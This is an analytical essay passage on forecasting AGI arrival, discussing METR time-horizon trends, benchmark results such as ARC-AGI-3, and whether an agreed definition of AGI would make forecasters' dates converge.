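METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, so the trend implied about 2.7 hours a year later. Opus 4.6 reached more than four times that. Extrapolating the trend correctly predicted rapid growth but greatly underestimated its speed.

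Faster growth was already visible in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Yet Greenblatt moved his AGI forecast later. There had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 fell far short. The subtitle on Redwood Research's blog was "AGI before 2029 now seems substantially less likely". Six months later, Opus 4.6 comfortably passed eight hours. The evidence for such a revision can therefore change quickly, though this does not prove Greenblatt wrong about 2029.

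*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, drew the opposite conclusion from METR's new task set. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and said this suggested a median of three years until AGI. It also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and this would become harder to sustain. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can expand it tenfold by adding only 9% to its total. Once it uses half, a tenfold expansion requires more than five times as much computing power overall.

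The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, even over a short extrapolation. The table shows when a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would reach one working month, or about 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a one-month horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 27 months | Spring 2028 |
| 135 days | 6.5-fold | 17 months | Summer 2027 |
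| 110 days | 10-fold | 14 months | Spring 2027 |

METR's original trend line suggested that AI would reach this point between 2027 and 2031, so all three dates fall in the first half of that range.

Some of the apparent speed-up came from changes to the measure. The January release added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and METR acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Forecasters who revised their dates after these changes were responding partly to faster progress and partly to improved measurement. An agreed measure of AGI would need similar revisions, and each one could change forecasts even if no new model had appeared.

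Using the trend to forecast a date for AGI also requires deciding which horizon counts. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and its human times are for people new to a project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of its horizon for software, the office work is between six and seven doublings behind, which is about two and a half years at the 2025 rate or nearly four at the original rate.

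Forecasters therefore use other evidence too. The reading list for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes METR's horizons alongside the Epoch Capabilities Index, the growth of computing capacity, the price of renting AI chips and the productivity of Anthropic's employees. If most forecasters agreed on one measure and neglected the rest, their predicted dates would be more alike but not necessarily more accurate.

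### When a single result changes a forecast

Some benchmark results have changed people's expectations very quickly. After o3's breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He pointed out that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Some people who had thought AGI might be a century away said the result made that much less plausible.

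A few weeks later, Chollet interpreted the score more narrowly. He said ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest test of fluid intelligence he could design, so passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but gave little indication of how close it was to a human. Such a result can rule out the most sceptical forecasts, but it gives little reason to choose between 2030 and 2045 as the date general AI arrives.

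Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported another revision prompted by GPT-6 Astra, saying that Chollet had brought forward his forecast for AGI because progress was twice as fast as he had expected. His statement, as a commenter quoted it in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex, is about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and gives no date for AGI, old or new. When the benchmark came out, he had expected a leading model to saturate it "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". Astra took about six months, so progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". He added that the speed of progress would surprise many people.

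It also isn't clear that his prediction failed. By November no model had saturated the test with the standard harness, so his original date of early 2027 could still be right. His condition also matters, because an early success would be less surprising and less informative about anything else if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

Even a real doubling of the rate of progress on one test need not halve the time to AGI. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in ten years and thinks that two of those years are needed to develop the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures. If those abilities take half as long to develop and nothing else changes, the forecast falls to nine years. It falls to five only if the forecaster takes the result as a sign that all progress towards AGI is twice as fast.

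How strongly a result should move a forecast depends on how likely it would have been if progress were slow. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 30% chance to AGI arriving soon. A high score has an 80% chance of appearing in that case, and a 40% chance if AGI is far away. After seeing the score, the forecaster should raise the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%

If developers train for the test, the score might have, say, a 70% chance of appearing even if AGI is far away. The same calculation would then give only 33%. This is Goodhart's law applied to forecasting. Developers would prepare more deliberately for a consensus measure than for an obscure test, so each high score on it would be weaker evidence.

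Agreement would still prevent some simple mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, exaggerated Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 by comparing its score using one harness to GPT-5.6 Sol's score using another. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. One was Astra's rate of false statements, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A measure with fixed rules and an independent tester would give forecasters more reliable numbers.

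An agreed measure would also settle which index forecasters follow. Epoch AI's index put Astra clearly ahead of 267 other models, according to Pixel Magazine, while Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as its predecessor. Forecasters who followed only Epoch AI's index had reason to revise their dates, while those who followed only Artificial Analysis had reason to keep theirs. But if the field had agreed on the less accurate index, all of them would have made the same mistake.

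### Do definitions matter more as AGI gets closer?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that definitions of AGI matter little while AGI is far off and more as it gets closer. The time horizon allows a numerical test of this idea. Suppose one group says AGI requires a one-month horizon at 50% reliability and another says 80%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, the stricter group must wait about 2.3 more doublings, or 16 months at the original rate.

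| Starting point | Wait for 50% reliability | Wait for 80% reliability | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) | 127 months | 144 months | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 (12 hours) | 27 months | 43 months | 61% |

The extra 16 months hardly mattered in 2019 because uncertainty about the trend mattered far more. A doubling time of four months instead of seven would have brought the 50% date forward by 55 months. From 2026, the same change brings it forward by only 11 months, less than the 16-month difference between the two definitions. People planning for AGI can therefore no longer reasonably ignore the dispute about reliability.

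The 2023 survey is a problem for Irving's argument. Respondents thought that machines able to do every task were 24 years away, and the wording still moved the date by 69 years. The argument works best when a known amount of steady progress separates two definitions, as in the table, and less well when one definition includes an obstacle that nobody knows how to overcome. For example, if a forecaster in 2019 thought robots would need another 50 years, their forecast for "AGI" could reasonably depend on whether the definition included assembling a model car.

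If Irving is broadly right, an agreed measure of AGI would have made little difference to forecasters a decade ago but is becoming more useful now. Agreement is also becoming harder to reach, because the choice of test harness or passing score can now decide whether a company's latest model qualifies as AGI. When AGI seemed distant, no company could gain much from a particular definition.

### Would forecasters disagree less?

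An agreed measure would remove the part of a disagreement that comes from using one term for different events. Two people who expect the same future but give dates of 2027 and 2045 because they define general AI differently would then give the same date. An agreed measure could also reveal disagreements that the vague term had hidden. Suppose two forecasters both say 2035, but one is optimistic about progress and uses a strict definition, while the other is pessimistic and uses a loose one. If both adopted the loose definition, the optimist's date might move to 2028 while the pessimist's stayed at 2035.

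Much of the remaining disagreement would be about what happens after a system passes. Suppose everyone expects AI to pass the agreed test in 2028, but one forecaster thinks AI will be doing most paid work by 2030 and another thinks this won't happen until 2048. Although they agree on the date of "AGI", they differ by 18 years about the event that most people care about.

People have accepted the result of a smaller test and still disagreed about its importance. Tests of ambiguous pronouns once seemed to require so much knowledge of the world that, as Greg Burnham recalls on the Epoch AI podcast, somebody included one in a short list of signs that AGI had arrived. Language models then mastered them. Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks this was a meaningful sign, because computers that use language flexibly would have been among the most important technologies of the decade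 even if progress had stopped there. Adamczewski doubts that AI at that level would have had much impact.

Adamczewski also describes a personal forecasting error of this kind. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected AI that could answer GPQA's difficult science questions to affect the economy much more than models did when they reached 50% on the test. A better forecast of the score would not have prevented this error, because Adamczewski overestimated how much the test revealed. Burnham replies that the enormous investment in AI is itself a large effect, and that people often expect more from a benchmark than it was built to measure.

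The reaction to Astra followed the same pattern. Hardly anyone in the Hacker News discussion disputed the score, but commenters disagreed about what it meant. intenex argued that a system that saturates the most famous test of progress towards AGI is effectively AGI. Others answered that ARC-AGI was only meant to find gaps between people and AI, that the harness had produced the result, or that AGI should mean a remote colleague who can do any computer-based task. One wanted a Turing test, and another replied that language models had passed one a year or two before.

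ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite test can confirm that a system meets this definition, so people will always be able to dispute what a perfect score means. They would have less reason to do so if results on the agreed test had reliably predicted performance elsewhere. Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, such as routine office work and new video games, and checking whether scores on both rise together. Even then, a developer might have bought training tasks that happened to resemble one of the tests.

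Forecasters could learn how passing the test relates to changes in the world by predicting separately when a system will pass and how long afterwards a particular change will follow, such as AI doing half of all remote work. Annual results, like those Metaculus had in mind for its benchmarking event, would show within a year or so who was good at predicting scores. It would take much longer to learn who understood what the scores meant, because the later changes have to happen first.
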